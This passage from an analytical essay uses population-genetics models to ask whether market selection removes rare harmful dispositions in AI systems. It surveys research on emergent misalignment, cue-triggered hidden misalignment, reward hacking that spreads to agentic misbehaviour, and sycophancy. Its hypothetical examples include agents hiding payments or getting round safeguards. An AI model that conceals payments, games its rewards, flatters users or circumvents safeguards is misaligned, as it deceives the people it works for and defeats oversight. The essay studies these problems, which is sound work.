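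The length of those stretches also matters. Physics Today's *Analysis reveals when evolution favors one mode of gene regulation over another* describes a model by Gerland and Hwa in which bacteria can control a gene in either of two ways. When food is scarce but its supply fluctuates much faster than mutations arise, neither way has an advantage. As the fluctuations lengthen, mutations have more time to accumulate and one way gains a growing advantage. So two situations with the same φ need not be equivalent if one recurs every few generations and the other is absent for thousands.

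### Time to remove a disposition

The easiest way to follow a disposition through a population is by its odds, the number of systems that have it divided by the number that don't. Each generation multiplies the odds by 1 − φs, which is close to e^(−φs) when φs is small. Going from half the population to 1 per cent means taking the odds from 1 to 1/99, and the time needed is

t ≈ ln 99 / (φs) ≈ 4.6 / (φs)

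If s is 0.5, a system whose disposition shows loses half of its future spread. When the disposition shows in every deployment, the formula gives about 9 generations for removal. (Exact halving takes about 7, since the approximation is rough for values this large.) When it shows in one deployment in a thousand, removal takes about 9,200 generations, or 4,600 years at two generations a year. Even when it shows in one deployment in ten (φ = 0.1), removal takes about 92 generations, or 46 years.

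These numbers, like all the AI numbers in this section, are round values chosen to make the arithmetic easy to follow. None comes from a measurement of an AI system.

Selection also acts slowly on good dispositions. Van Dyken and Wade show that rare expression hinders the spread of beneficial mutations too, and that genes for rare environments end up less well adapted to those environments. Suppose one purchasing agent is unusually firm in refusing to deceive the board. If almost nobody asks it to, a successor without that firmness will do about as well.

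### New cases and the standing share

Removal is only half of the account, because new training can produce the disposition again in systems that did not have it. Let μ be the fraction of systems without the disposition that acquire it in each generation, and q the share of the population that has it. Selection gives the systems without it a relative advantage of φsq, and new cases take away a fraction μ of them. The two balance when φsq = μ, so the standing share is

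q = μ / (φs)

Geneticists call this mutation-selection balance. For animals with two copies of each gene, the University of British Columbia's *Selection, part 2* gives it as μ/(hs), where h measures how much of the harm shows in an animal with only one faulty copy. An AI system has one set of weights and no second copy to mask a fault, so h is 1.

A fully recessive gene (h = 0) is itself a case of rare expression. A faulty copy does harm only when paired with another, which happens with probability q, so q replaces φ. The balance becomes q = μ/(qs), which gives the textbook result for recessive genes, q = √(μ/s).

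With μ = 0.0001 and s = 0.5, the standing share is 0.02 per cent when the disposition always shows and 20 per cent when it shows once in a thousand deployments. LibreTexts' *The Interaction of Selection Mutation and Migration* derives the balance by assuming that selection is strong compared with mutation, which keeps the harmful gene rare. For systems that developers copy whole, the formula also holds when the disposition is common, up to a share of 100 per cent. With these values, the share reaches 100 per cent at φ = 0.0002, or one deployment in 5,000. At lower values of φ, selection removes cases more slowly than new ones arise, and eventually every system has the disposition.

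At φ = 0.001, a population disturbed from its balance needs about 2,500 generations to recover most of the way. AI has been through far fewer, so a calculated balance shows which way a disposition's frequency would drift if nothing else changed, but not how common the disposition is now.

### When chance decides

Both calculations so far ignore luck, which is safe only in large populations. In a small one, a system may win or lose for reasons unrelated to the disposition, such as a rival's bankruptcy or a well-timed launch. *When Is Selection Effective?* (Gravel, 2016) explains that selection is more effective in larger populations because drift, the biological version of this luck already described in killifish, is weaker there. In the simplest models, selection decides the outcome when φs is well above 1/N, where N is the number of competing individuals, and chance decides it when φs is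 well below 1/N.

Suppose there are 20 competing AI systems, so that 1/N is 0.05. A disposition with s = 0.5 and φ = 0.001 has φs = 0.0005, a hundred times too small to matter. The Moran model, a standard description of chance in small populations, makes this concrete. At each step a random system retires and another supplies its replacement, with more successful systems more likely to be the supplier. If one system starts with the disposition, the chance that all the systems eventually descend from it is

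(1 − 1/f) / (1 − 1/f^N), where f = 1 − φs

A disposition with no effect at all would have a chance of 1/N, or 5 per cent.

| Expression frequency φ | φs, with s = 0.5 | Generations to fall from 50% to 1% | Standing share, with μ = 0.0001 | Chance that one carrier among 20 takes over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 9 | 0.02% | about 1 in a million |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 92 | 0.2% | 2.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 920 | 2% | 4.8% |
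| 0.001 | 0.0005 | 9,200 | 20% | 5.0% |

The third and fourth columns describe very large populations and don't apply to the lower rows in a population of 20. If ten of the 20 systems start with the disposition, chance alone will typically make it universal or extinct within about 15 to 30 generations, long before selection could have much effect. At φ = 0.001 the two outcomes are almost equally likely, whereas at φ = 1 the disposition becomes universal in about one trial in a thousand.

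Most of the change in the last column comes between the first two rows. Van Dyken and Wade similarly find that rare expression increases genetic variation most in large populations. In a small population, the spread of most mildly harmful traits already depends mainly on chance, so having one of them show less often makes little difference.

Selection also removes slightly harmful mutations more effectively in some populations than in others. *Evidence for Widespread Degradation of Gene Control Regions in Hominid Genomes* estimates that humans have accumulated about 140,000 such mutations, and chimpanzees about as many, that selection would have removed in mice and rats. Each lowers its carrier's fitness by less than one part in ten thousand, which is below 1/N for the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees. The decline need not continue forever, because selection against each further mutation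 may strengthen as they accumulate. Selection against rare faults in AI systems could strengthen in the same way if several began to show together.

### What N, μ and a generation could mean for AI

N is closer to the number of separately trained models than to the number of running copies. A popular model may run as a million copies, but they share one set of weights and the developer replaces them together, so they count as one competitor. Even the number of separately trained models overstates N when developers build mostly on a few of them.

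Biologists calculate the effective size of a population from the chance that two individuals have the same parent. Suppose that one of 20 systems is the basis for half of all successors and the other nineteen share the rest equally. Two successors picked at random then come from the same system about 26 per cent of the time, as they would if there were fewer than four systems with equal shares. With an effective number this small, a disposition that halves a system's spread when it shows has to show in roughly half of all deployments before selection reliably outweighs luck.

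N can also be large, because companies adapt shared base models to their own uses and there may be thousands of such variants. Dispositions that adaptation changes then vary among thousands of competitors, while those inherited unchanged vary only among the few base models. Within the same market, selection could be effective on the first kind of disposition and have almost no effect on the second.

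The rate μ is harder to estimate. For a single gene it is the rate of a rare copying error, while for AI it would be the chance that new training gives a disposition to a system that lacked it. Training adjusts a vast number of weights together, so this chance may be far above one in ten thousand. If it were one in a hundred, with s still at 0.5, selection could not hold back any disposition that shows in fewer than one deployment in fifty. The formula also treats each new case as independent, but developers borrow methods from one another, so the same disposition might arise in many systems at once.

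LibreTexts' derivation leaves out mutation in the opposite direction. This is a serious omission for AI, because retraining may accidentally remove a disposition as well as introduce one. If retraining introduces a disposition at rate μ and removes it at rate ν, and the disposition never shows, its share settles at μ/(μ + ν), whatever harm it could do. With both rates at 5 per cent a generation, half of all systems would eventually have it.

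The slime mould *Dictyostelium* is an example of this two-way balance. In *Inferring Adaptive Codon Preference to Understand Sources of Selection*, de Oliveira, Morales and colleagues (2021) estimated how often each of the four letters of its DNA mutates into each of the others. The rates favour A and T so heavily that, without selection, G and C would make up 12.2 per cent of the genome. They make up 14 per cent of the DNA within and between genes that does not code for protein, and about 27 per cent of coding DNA, where changes matter more. Most amino acids can be encoded by several DNA sequences, and the predicted effect of mutation alone explains 83 per cent of the variation in how often the organism uses each one. Where selection is weak, the genome is close to what mutation alone would produce. By the same reasoning, how common a hidden disposition is among AI systems would depend largely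 on what training tends to produce. For the rarest situations, that makes the previous section's two candidates, learning from text and spillover from rewarded behaviour, more important than market selection.

The figures depend most on what counts as a generation. In the market, a generation is one round of replacement, which may take several months or a year. During training, the system changes at every update. The update formula in the previous section contains a similar product, with p(x), the share of training situations, in place of φ and the score in place of s. The parallel is loose, because an update changes one system rather than choosing between several. Still, a training run may contain many thousands of updates, so a situation that makes up a thousandth of the training tasks can shape the system within one run. If the situation were equally frequent in the market, selection there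 would take millennia to have a similar effect.

The value of φ also depends on what we count. Take the first section's trigger, which comes up in one conversation in a million, and suppose each conversation is with a different user who leaves for good if it goes wrong. If we count conversations, φ is one in a million and s is 1. If we count systems, φ is close to 1, because a widely used system will show the fault within days, but s is only about one in a million, the share of users lost. The product φs is about the same either way. It grows only if people who never encountered the fault hear about it and react. A fault that makes the news might drive away half the system's users, which would make φs about 0.5.

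### Why severity makes up for rarity only so far

The strength of selection depends only on the product φs, so a rare disposition can face selection as strong as a common one if each expression reduces the system's future spread by more. Suppose an agent's habit of ordering the wrong paper shows in a fifth of deployments and reduces future spread by 1 per cent when it does, so that φs is 0.002. Hiding a payment would face equally strong selection if it showed in one deployment in a hundred and reduced future spread by 20 per cent, or in one in five hundred and ended it. If it showed in only one in a thousand, selection against it would be weaker than against the paper habit, even if it ended future spread each time.

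The limit exists because s is a proportion. Stanford University (2023), in a genetics textbook, defines fitness as the expected number of offspring one generation later, which cannot be negative. An animal can lose at most all its future offspring, and an AI system can lose at most all its future spread. So s cannot exceed 1, and φs cannot exceed φ. With 20 competitors, a disposition that shows in fewer than about one deployment in twenty is in the range where chance dominates, even if a single expression ends the system's spread.

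Selection against a failure is strongest at s = 1, when the system responsible is left with no successors, but the harm to other people has no such limit. If one failure ruins a company and another ruins a country, and each has this effect on the system responsible, s is 1 in both cases and selection acts no more strongly against the worse one. Selection does not act at all on a failure that discredits every AI system equally, because systems with the disposition then do no worse than systems without it. It is also hard for s to reach 1, because the loss must come while the system still has successors to lose. A long delay before discovery therefore lowers s.

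Gains, unlike losses, can be greater than 1, because a system that behaved admirably in a crisis might attract far more successors than it otherwise would have. But in a market of 20, the most a system can do is replace all the others, which is a gain of 19 times its ordinary share. At φ = 0.001 the expected advantage is therefore at most 0.019, still below 1/N (0.05). Buyers might flock to whichever system came through the last panic best, but panics would have to be fairly frequent for this to shape the population.

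The formula implies that a partial repair weakens selection against what remains of the problem. Suppose a disposition shows in a tenth of deployments, and the developer trains the system to behave well in the most common triggering situations without changing the disposition itself. If φ falls to 0.001, users are better off because the failure is a hundred times less frequent, but selection against the disposition is also a hundred times weaker. With 20 competitors, selection was borderline effective before the repair and is far too weak afterwards.

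### Genes that organisms seldom use

The φs rule predicts that genes used in only some generations or individuals will contain more harmful variants and evolve faster than genes in constant use. Biologists can check this in genomes, and they have done so most thoroughly with the social genes of slime moulds, which the cells use only when they gather after food runs out. As the first section described, de Oliveira and colleagues found extra variety in these genes that conflict between cells did not explain.

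The social genes also showed more damage than expected. In 79 of them, at least one strain had a mutation that cuts the protein short, compared with 46 to 72 in random sets of the same number of genes. Twelve social genes were partly or wholly missing from at least one strain, where two to ten were expected. Both differences are modest and only just statistically significant, but they fit the claim that selection removes harmful variants less efficiently from these genes. The comparison with a distantly related strain from Mexico fits too, since social genes had changed more than other genes between the two strains. Their proteins had still changed less than they would have without selection, so selection on them is weaker but still present.

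De Oliveira and colleagues checked whether the social genes vary more because they are unimportant, rather than because of φ. Selection on a gene is weak if the organism can do without it, however often the gene is used. They repeated the analysis with only the social genes that related species share and use in the same way, and again without the least active genes. The extra variety remained both times. It also appeared in a separate group of genes that were silent at every stage they measured, and which the cells presumably use in some other circumstance. They then tested how well the proportion of purely social genes in each of several groups of genes predicted the group's variety. This proportion accounted for 96 per cent of the differences in overall variety and 86 per cent of the differences in how fast proteins evolved.

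They could not check the formula, because φ and s are both unknown. Nobody counted how many generations of solitary life pass between gatherings, which is needed to calculate φ. Researchers can usually estimate the strength of selection from genomes only in combination with population size. In their study of ageing, for example, Cheng and Kirkpatrick estimated the product of effective population size and s for each gene.

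Genes that only one sex uses come closer to a test with a known φ. In fruit flies, mothers put the product of the gene *bicoid* into their eggs, where it tells the embryo which end is the head. Males pass the gene on but never use it, so φ is one half. *Maternal Expression Relaxes Constraint on Innovation of the Anterior Determinant, bicoid* compares it with *zen*, a related gene. *Bicoid* varies more, and relaxed selection explains most of the difference even if mutations in the two genes are equally harmful.

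Evidence from other species points the same way. Pea aphids with identical genes can grow into different body forms, and Purandare, Bickel and colleagues (2014), in *Accelerated evolution of morph-biased genes in pea aphids*, report faster evolution in genes that are more active in one form than another. In the cress *Arabidopsis*, *Weaker selection on genes with treatment-specific expression* reports weaker selection on genes that respond only to particular growing conditions. Its full title describes this as consistent with a limit on how flexible the plant can become. Biologists have spent decades looking for fitness costs that stop organisms from adjusting to every circumstance, and have often found none or only weak ones. Weak selection on rarely used responses may be a better explanation, because a response that decays between uses is hard to keep even if it does the organism no harm.

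Weak selection could also cause rare use, rather than result from it. *Neutral and adaptive explanations for an association between caste-biased gene expression* raises the possibility that a gene already under weak selection falls silent by chance in one body form, and so comes to be used rarely. Leichty, Pfennig and colleagues (2012) raised the same question about flexible development in general in *Relaxed selection on rates of molecular evolution*. This explanation seems less likely for the slime moulds, because the pattern held among genes that related species have kept in social use. It is harder to rule out for the aphids and the cress on this evidence.

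Cryptic variation that builds up while selection cannot act on it can matter later. *Epigenetic Mechanisms Underlying Developmental Plasticity in Horned Beetles* (Valena and Moczek, 2012) cites selection experiments on fruit flies, *Arabidopsis*, fungi, and butterflies and moths in which new or harsh conditions exposed this variation and selection then acted on it quickly. The equivalent in an AI market would be a change of circumstances that raised φ for many dispositions at once, exposing differences between systems that people already relied on.

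The slime moulds also show when the rule does not apply. Experimenters had earlier identified 99 "cheater" genes, in which a mutation lets a strain claim more than its share of the spores when it mixes with others. These genes affect the rare social stage, yet de Oliveira and colleagues found that they are no more variable, and evolve no faster, than the rest of the genome. Cells use them about as much in solitary life as in the social stage, which fits the first section's account of how everyday use protects genes. Among genes used in both stages, a moderate bias towards the social one made no difference to how variable they were either. In the formula, φ stays close to 1 because a faulty copy does damage in ordinary life, even when its effect on cheating shows only once in many generations.

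## Whether AI dispositions are specific to situations

The φs rule assumes that a disposition has no effect until its situation arises. But a purchasing agent that would hide a payment for the chief executive might also be too eager to please on ordinary days, and agree with a manager who has plainly miscounted the stock. If users object and replace the agent, they also remove its readiness to hide payments, even if no executive ever asked it to hide one. If the two tendencies are unrelated, selection on everyday behavior cannot affect the rare one, and the φs rule applies in full.

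How long rare harms persist therefore depends on whether behaviour in ordinary and rare situations has a common cause. Before there was evidence on AI, biologists debated whether the same genes have effects at different ages, and psychologists and philosophers debated whether the same traits shape a person's behaviour in different circumstances.

### Are harmful mutations confined to late ages?

Medawar's five-year flaw does nothing before five years, but real mutations may rarely be so clear-cut. *Senescence evolution under the catastrophic accumulation of deleterious mutations* argues that harm cannot depend strictly on time, so something that changes with age, such as a build-up of metabolic products, must trigger it.

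Brengdahl, Kimber and colleagues (2020), in *Deleterious mutations show increasing negative effects with age in Drosophila melanogaster*, bred each of 20 mutations into a large laboratory population of fruit flies. They counted the eggs of 500 to 550 females with each mutation, and of as many ordinary females, at 5, 19 and 33 days of age. Sixteen of the mutations reduced fertility, 15 of them detectably at day 5, and in 14 of the 16 the harm grew with age. The mutations that did the most harm at day 5 also tended to do the most at day 33, with a rank correlation of 0.62 (1 would mean exactly the same order). Selection acts on such mutations in young flies and keeps them rare, which also reduces harm later in life.

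All 20 mutations had fairly large effects, however, because small ones would have been impossible to detect individually. Earlier studies of spontaneous mutations in the same species found larger effects early in life than late. Brengdahl and colleagues suspect that the frailest flies in those studies died before anyone could measure them in old age.

The evidence from mice is more mixed. Arends, Ashbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of genetic and somatic trade-offs in ageing and mortality*, mapped 29 regions of the genome that affect lifespan in 6,438 mice. Five regions had an effect only among mice that had lived past 860 days, five had a fairly steady effect from youth onwards, and twelve had an effect that reversed with age. The regions are long enough to hold many genes, so some reversals may come from neighbouring genes rather than from one gene with opposite effects at different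 ages. The contrast with flies could arise because the mouse variants were already present in established laboratory strains, where selection may long since have removed most of those that did serious harm early in life.

Late-onset diseases in humans are often not confined to late life. *Negative Selection on BRCA1 Susceptibility Alleles Sheds Light on the Population Genetics* models selection against faulty versions of the BRCA1 gene, which raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. In the model, selection was considerable across a wide range of average ages of onset, because some carriers fall ill young even when the average is late. Metcalf, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *How and why does aging occur?*, report that selection acts against many mutations known to cause late-onset disease. They offer several possible reasons, including help from grandparents and harmful effects that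 are correlated across ages.

The purchasing agent's fault may also show in more ordinary situations. Chief executives seldom ask anyone to hide a payment from the board, but a manager might well ask the agent to leave a late delivery out of the weekly summary. If the agent gives in to both requests, φ is the frequency of the minor request. Estimating φ from the catastrophic request alone would then understate selection, perhaps by a large factor.

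Some faults are still confined to narrow circumstances. *Experimental evolution of aging in a bacterium* describes a laboratory population in which a mutation that harmed cells late in life, without harming them earlier, became common where selection on late life was weak. The results also suggest that such mutations may be rare.

### The dispute over character

Psychologists had a similar dispute about people. In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), Walter Mischel argued that a person's behaviour in one situation is a poor guide to their behaviour in another, with correlations that seldom exceed about 0.3. Situationism, which grew out of this work, holds that seemingly trivial circumstances explain much of what people do. The philosophers Gilbert Harman and John Doris used it to argue against virtue ethics, which puts good character at the centre of morality (summarised in Oxford Bibliographies,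 2013). Montmarquet's *Moral Character and Social Science Research* describes their target as the common-sense belief that some people have more than others of a general disposition to make and act on sound moral judgments. Doris accepted that people have narrow, "local" traits, such as honesty in one familiar setting.

Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that single occasions are noisy. *Temporal Stability and Cross Situational* recounts his finding that reliability climbs as researchers average over more occasions, and Rushton (1983) applied the same principle to twelve areas of developmental research, the consistency of moral character among them. If single occasions correlate at ρ, then two separate averages of n occasions each correlate at

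Rₙ = nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between single occasions is ρ = 0.3, averages of ten occasions correlate at 0.81 and averages of a hundred at 0.98. So a person can have a stable character that almost no single act reveals.

Character can therefore still describe how people behave on the whole, and questionnaire scores on broad traits predict average behaviour, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.56. Character is much less useful for predicting behaviour in a crisis, because a crisis is a single occasion. The correlation between a perfectly known long-run average and one new act cannot exceed √ρ, which is 0.55 when ρ is 0.3. Even after years of observation, 70 per cent of the variation in that act would remain unexplained. The formula also holds only if the new occasion resembles the old ones, which a fraud or a panic may not.

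Mischel later moved to a middle position. In 1995 he and Yuichi Shoda argued that people differ in stable patterns of the form "if this situation, then that behaviour", so inconsistency across situations can itself be a lasting feature of a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* treats their model as one of four empirical approaches to character, alongside situationism. Dispositions as defined for AI systems fit this model well.

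Psychologists also distinguish strong situations, in which most people act alike whatever their personality, from weak ones, in which personality affects behavior more. Almost everybody stops at a red light, bold or timid, so stopping doesn't show which they are. Routine purchasing is a strong situation for an AI agent, since an agent with almost any motivation would order the right paper. Buyers can probably learn more about an agent from ordinary tasks with no obvious right answer than from any number of correct orders.

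### A narrow fault that spreads

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues took chat models that behaved well and fine-tuned them, training them further on a small, specialised set of examples. In each example a user asked for Python code and the assistant supplied code with a security hole, without mentioning it. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

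Models trained on secure code showed no such change, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Betley and colleagues proposed that an innocent request explains the bad code, so training on it does not push the assistant toward malice. If that is right, the models that did change had learned something closer to a character than a habit of careless programming.

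Emergent misalignment, though a worry for developers, would help selection, because a fault learned in one domain would also appear in ordinary conversation, where any user could object to it. The rates are high enough to notice. In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, Saxena (2026) trained three open models on harmful medical advice and then asked them eight open-ended questions, such as what they would do as world leader. Another model judged between 9.5 and 23.5 per cent of the answers to be misaligned, meaning coherent and clearly harmful or ill-intentioned.

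One explanation for the spread involves personas, the characters that a model can adopt in conversation. On this view, narrow bad examples turn the model's usual helpful assistant into a malicious one in every situation. Some measurements of models' internal activity are consistent with this. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the changes fine-tuning made to a model's internal activity on the training prompts overlapped moderately to strongly with the changes on unrelated test questions. Activity recorded before the fine-tuning also held some information about which answers would go bad, so a developer might be able to guess in advance where trouble will appear, although Zhang and colleagues describe some of these signals only as potential ones.

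A single character may explain only part of the results. The same experiments found that misalignment was broad but uneven across questions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) tracked eight kinds of misbehaviour in eight open models after fine-tuning on 13 datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates could have very different mixes of misbehaviour. A buyer who noticed that something was wrong with such a model would still not know how it would act in a particular crisis.

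*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) questions how robust the phenomenon is. In its experiments, a few good examples seemed to undo the misalignment almost at once, but much of that effect came from differences in response length. After the experimenters evened out the lengths, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. The paper also finds only limited evidence of stable internal signatures. The narrow training did induce misalignment, so the link between one behaviour and others is real in these models, but it seems looser than the idea of a single persona implies.

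### A fault that stays behind a cue

Researchers have also produced models whose misalignment does not show in ordinary conversation. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned models on collections of recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. The models gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but when a question mentioned the sea or fishing, some of their answers were misaligned in ways unrelated to cooking. When a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip, 8.7 per cent of replies from a GPT-4o model trained on a mixture with 20 per cent poisonous recipes were misaligned, compared with none when the user was on a road trip.

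Their other experiments tested remedies that developers might use, including mixing harmless conversations into the bad data, adding harmless training afterwards, and rewording the training requests so that the bad behaviour seems acceptable. Each remedy removed all or nearly all of the misalignment in standard tests, but left some that a cue could bring out. Saxena ran a more extreme experiment in which every training example was harmful and every request asked for the answer between a start marker and an end marker. Even with no good examples to contrast with the bad ones, the models behaved well or nearly so without that formatting request after the medical training.

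| Training | Cue in the test | Misaligned without the cue | Misaligned with the cue | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat (GPT-4o) | Request to answer as a Python string | under 0.4% | 22.3% | Dubiński and colleagues |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats (GPT-4o) | The same | near 0% | 0.41% | Dubiński and colleagues |
| Insecure code requested for legitimate purposes (GPT-4.1) | Question framed as material for a class | near 0% | 7.1% | Dubiński and colleagues |
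| Harmful medical advice, always with the formatting request (three open models) | The same formatting request | 0.0–1.0% | 12.2–22.8% | Saxena |
| Extreme sports advice, same design | The same | 1.25–2.5% | 8.75–26.25% | Saxena |
| Risky financial advice, same design | The same | 6.25–16.25% | 21.25–40% | Saxena |

Harmless training mixed in with the bad left a strong hidden fault (first row), but harmless training given afterwards removed most of both the hidden and the visible fault (second row). Ordinary training can therefore change behaviour that appears mainly with a cue, although the 0.41 per cent rate with the cue is still about ten times the rate without it.

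Financial advice leaked into ordinary answers far more than medical advice did. Saxena attributes this to ideas such as risk and return appearing throughout general knowledge, which makes them hard for a model to confine to one context. If a willingness to conceal money is as hard to confine as a taste for bad investments, the agent with the hidden payment might also show it in ordinary situations, which would be mildly good news.

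The cues that trigger a behaviour can be hard to predict. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give answers that matched Hitler's biography, under an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when playing a role. The instruction kept the behaviour out of ordinary use in most of the models. When it was present, the models answered "Hitler" nearly every time they were asked their name, compared with 31 per cent of the time for models trained without it. An instruction never to adopt an unexpected character also triggered the behaviour in a substantial share of replies, which a tester who tried only the obvious trigger would have missed.

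In all of these experiments, the researchers planted the bad examples themselves. Anthropic's November 2025 study, by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, came closer to commercial practice. Their model learned to cheat on its tasks during production reinforcement learning, earning high scores without doing the work properly, and this led it to misbehave in other settings. After chat-style safety training, the model behaved well in chat but still misbehaved when working as an agent, so a buyer who judged it by chatting with it would have formed the wrong impression.

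In the planted cases, the cue also came from the training data. A model that behaves badly only near fish was trained on data that paired fish with poison. If a hidden payment or a financial panic appears nowhere in training, the model has no such association with it, and its response has to come from what it learned elsewhere. Emergent misalignment is an example of behaviour in untrained situations, and the evidence there favours a loose link between how a model behaves in trained and untrained situations. The danger is greater for situations that appear in training rarely but in a distinctive form, because training can attach a separate response to them.

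### Do a model's values hold across contexts?

The fine-tuning experiments start from deliberately damaged models. Other research tests whether undamaged models keep the same values and personalities when the setting changes. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compares what models declare with what they choose. It uses a standard questionnaire on ten basic human values, such as security and benevolence, and a collection of realistic decision scenarios called VALACT-15K. Declared values matched choices only weakly, in both the models and the human participants. Therefore, although asking a model about its values is the cheapest test a buyer has, the answer is poor evidence of what the model would do about a hidden payment.

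*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reports that models' values swing when a question is open to subjective judgment, yet resist attempts to correct them. If this holds generally, both findings make selection harder, because evaluators can learn little from a value that changes with the framing, and a value that resists correction may survive even after someone has seen it fail.

*Personality Expression Across Contexts* (2026) found more continuity. The study assigned language-model agents high or low levels of particular traits and observed them in several kinds of dialogue. Agents with high and low levels differed consistently, but the context changed the size of the difference. A context that mutes such differences would turn them into cryptic variation.

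*PTCBENCH* (2026) measures a model's personality in a neutral setting and again after placing it in one of six locations, such as a workplace or a party, or after one of six life events, such as divorce or unemployment. These situations are all ordinary, though some are upsetting. A model could be stable across all twelve and still change when asked to conceal a crime. Epstein's averages have the same limit, because they describe ordinary conduct and don't show how people behave in other situations.

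### How much correlation would be enough?

Animal breeders have long known that selecting for one trait also changes others. They call the change a correlated response, and it depends on how strongly the traits are genetically correlated. The same reasoning gives a test for AI. Suppose that half of all systems have a harmful disposition, and let r be the correlation between having it and behaving worse in ordinary use. Systems with the disposition then score, on average, 2r standard deviations worse on ordinary behaviour than systems without it. (The standard deviation measures the usual spread between systems.) Let β be the fraction of successors a system loses for each standard deviation by which its ordinary behaviour is worse. The total disadvantage of having the disposition is then

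φs + 2rβ

The first term is selection through the rare situation itself, and the second is selection through ordinary use. Their sum replaces φs in the earlier formulas for removal time and standing share. The table uses φ = 0.001, s = 0.5 and β = 0.2, which are again round values for illustration. New training gives the disposition to one system in a hundred each generation.

| Correlation r | Total disadvantage | Generations to fall from 50% to 1%, ignoring new cases | Standing share with new cases |
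|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0005 | 9,200 | 100% |
| 0.01 | 0.0045 | 1,000 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.0405 | 114 | 25% |
| 0.3 | 0.1205 | 38 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 0.2005 | 23 | 5% |
| 0.8 | 0.3205 | 14 | 3% |

Even if the correlation r between behavior in ordinary use and behavior in the rare situation is too weak to notice, it can produce more selection than the rare situation does. At r = 0.01, ordinary use accounts for eight-ninths of all selection against the disposition. But r must be about 0.3 or higher for the disposition to be uncommon after 40 generations, or 20 years at two generations a year. Chance also affects which systems succeed. With 20 equal competitors, selection and chance have equal effects when r is about 0.125, so r must be well above that for selection to be reliable. In the earlier example where one system supplies half of all successors, the effects are equal when r is about 0.65.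 If the trait that pleases customers is the one that does harm in a crisis, r is negative and ordinary selection makes that trait more common.

Nobody has measured r for the kind of crisis that matters here. The fly mutations would come near the bottom row, since a rank correlation of 0.62 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.8 if the effects follow a bell curve. For AI, a rough calculation from Saxena's figures gives a correlation of about 0.65 between misalignment rates with and without the cue, across nine combinations of three models and three subjects. With so few cases, the true value could plausibly lie anywhere from zero to 0.9. The calculation also covers only models trained to misbehave, so it measures how much such models misbehave even without the cue, and the three medical ones hardly did.

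Those three models show a weakness in the test, because an average correlation hides differences between systems. Suppose that 50 of every 100 systems have the disposition and that 5 of those 50 show no sign of it in ordinary use. Selection can remove the other 45, so the disposition declines quickly at first. The 5 hidden cases are then about 9 per cent of the 55 systems left. From then on r is zero, so selection acts only through φs and the share hardly falls. New training would add both visible and hidden cases, and selection would again remove mostly the visible ones.

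The useful correlation is therefore the one among systems that have already passed ordinary selection, measured by staging rare situations for each of them. Measuring it would take many separately trained systems. With 20, a measured correlation of 0.3 would be compatible with a true value between about −0.16 and 0.66. At the low end of that range, selection would spread the fault, and at the high end it would remove the fault within a few decades.

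## Traits that help in ordinary use and harm in rare crises

A trait that makes an AI system behave well in ordinary use can also make it behave badly in a crisis. Suppose the purchasing agent that would hide a payment for the chief executive is also the one that argues least, and managers like it for that reason. Each satisfied manager makes the company slightly more likely to keep the agent, and the developer slightly more likely to build its next one on it. Ordinary selection then spreads the disposition that would cause harm in a crisis, as natural selection can spread a gene that helps the young and harms the old.

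### The condition for spread

Let b be the proportion by which a disposition raises a system's future spread in everyday use. For every successor that a system without the disposition leaves, a system with it leaves on average

(1 + b)(1 − φs) ≈ 1 + b − φs

so the disposition spreads when

b > φs

If b is 1 per cent and s is 0.5, the disposition spreads whenever the crisis arises in fewer than 2 per cent of deployments. Even if a single failure ends a system's spread for good, s is 1, its maximum, and the threshold is still 1 per cent.

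A neglected fault settles at the frequency where new cases balance weak selection, or drifts by chance if there are few competitors. A fault with a benefit above φs spreads towards 100 per cent even if training rarely produces it, and a developer who happens to remove it ends up with a less popular product. The benefit can be too small for anyone to notice. In the previous section's formula, b = −2rβ, so when β is 0.2, a correlation of −0.025 gives a benefit of 1 per cent.

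A benefit this small also spreads the disposition slowly. At φ = 0.001, the disposition would need about 970 generations to go from 1 to 99 per cent of a large population. In a market of 20 systems, the benefit raises the chance that one carrier's descendants take over only from 5 to about 5.5 per cent. A benefit of 10 per cent would cut the time to fewer than 100 generations and raise the chance to nearly 11 per cent. Training works much faster than the market, and if the training tasks never include the crisis, any gain in everyday score is enough for training to favour the disposition.

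Two signs would point to a trade-off behind a fault in AI systems: removing the fault makes a system less popular, and separate lineages share the fault. Austad and Hoffman used the equivalent signs for genes.

### Agreeableness, persistence and obedience

Three traits of AI systems are plausible candidates, but the evidence for them is uneven.

| Trait | Ordinary benefit | Cost in a crisis | Evidence for the benefit | Evidence for the cost |
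|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | Users feel respected and satisfied | The system confirms a delusion or a disastrous plan | Experiments with users | Reports of individual cases |
| Persistence in finishing tasks | More work gets done without supervision | The system gets round a safeguard that blocks the task | Mostly assumed | Incidents and staged tests |
| Obedience to whoever gives instructions | The system does what people ask without argument | It carries out a dishonest or dangerous order | Mostly assumed | Tests of rule-breaking |

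In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and the new version flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI later explained that the update drew on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users in trials had liked the new version, and the company released it although some expert testers felt something was off. *Position* (2026), which argues for optimising models for users' well-being, treats OpenAI's withdrawals of flattering updates as a sign that the problem is not a rare accident.

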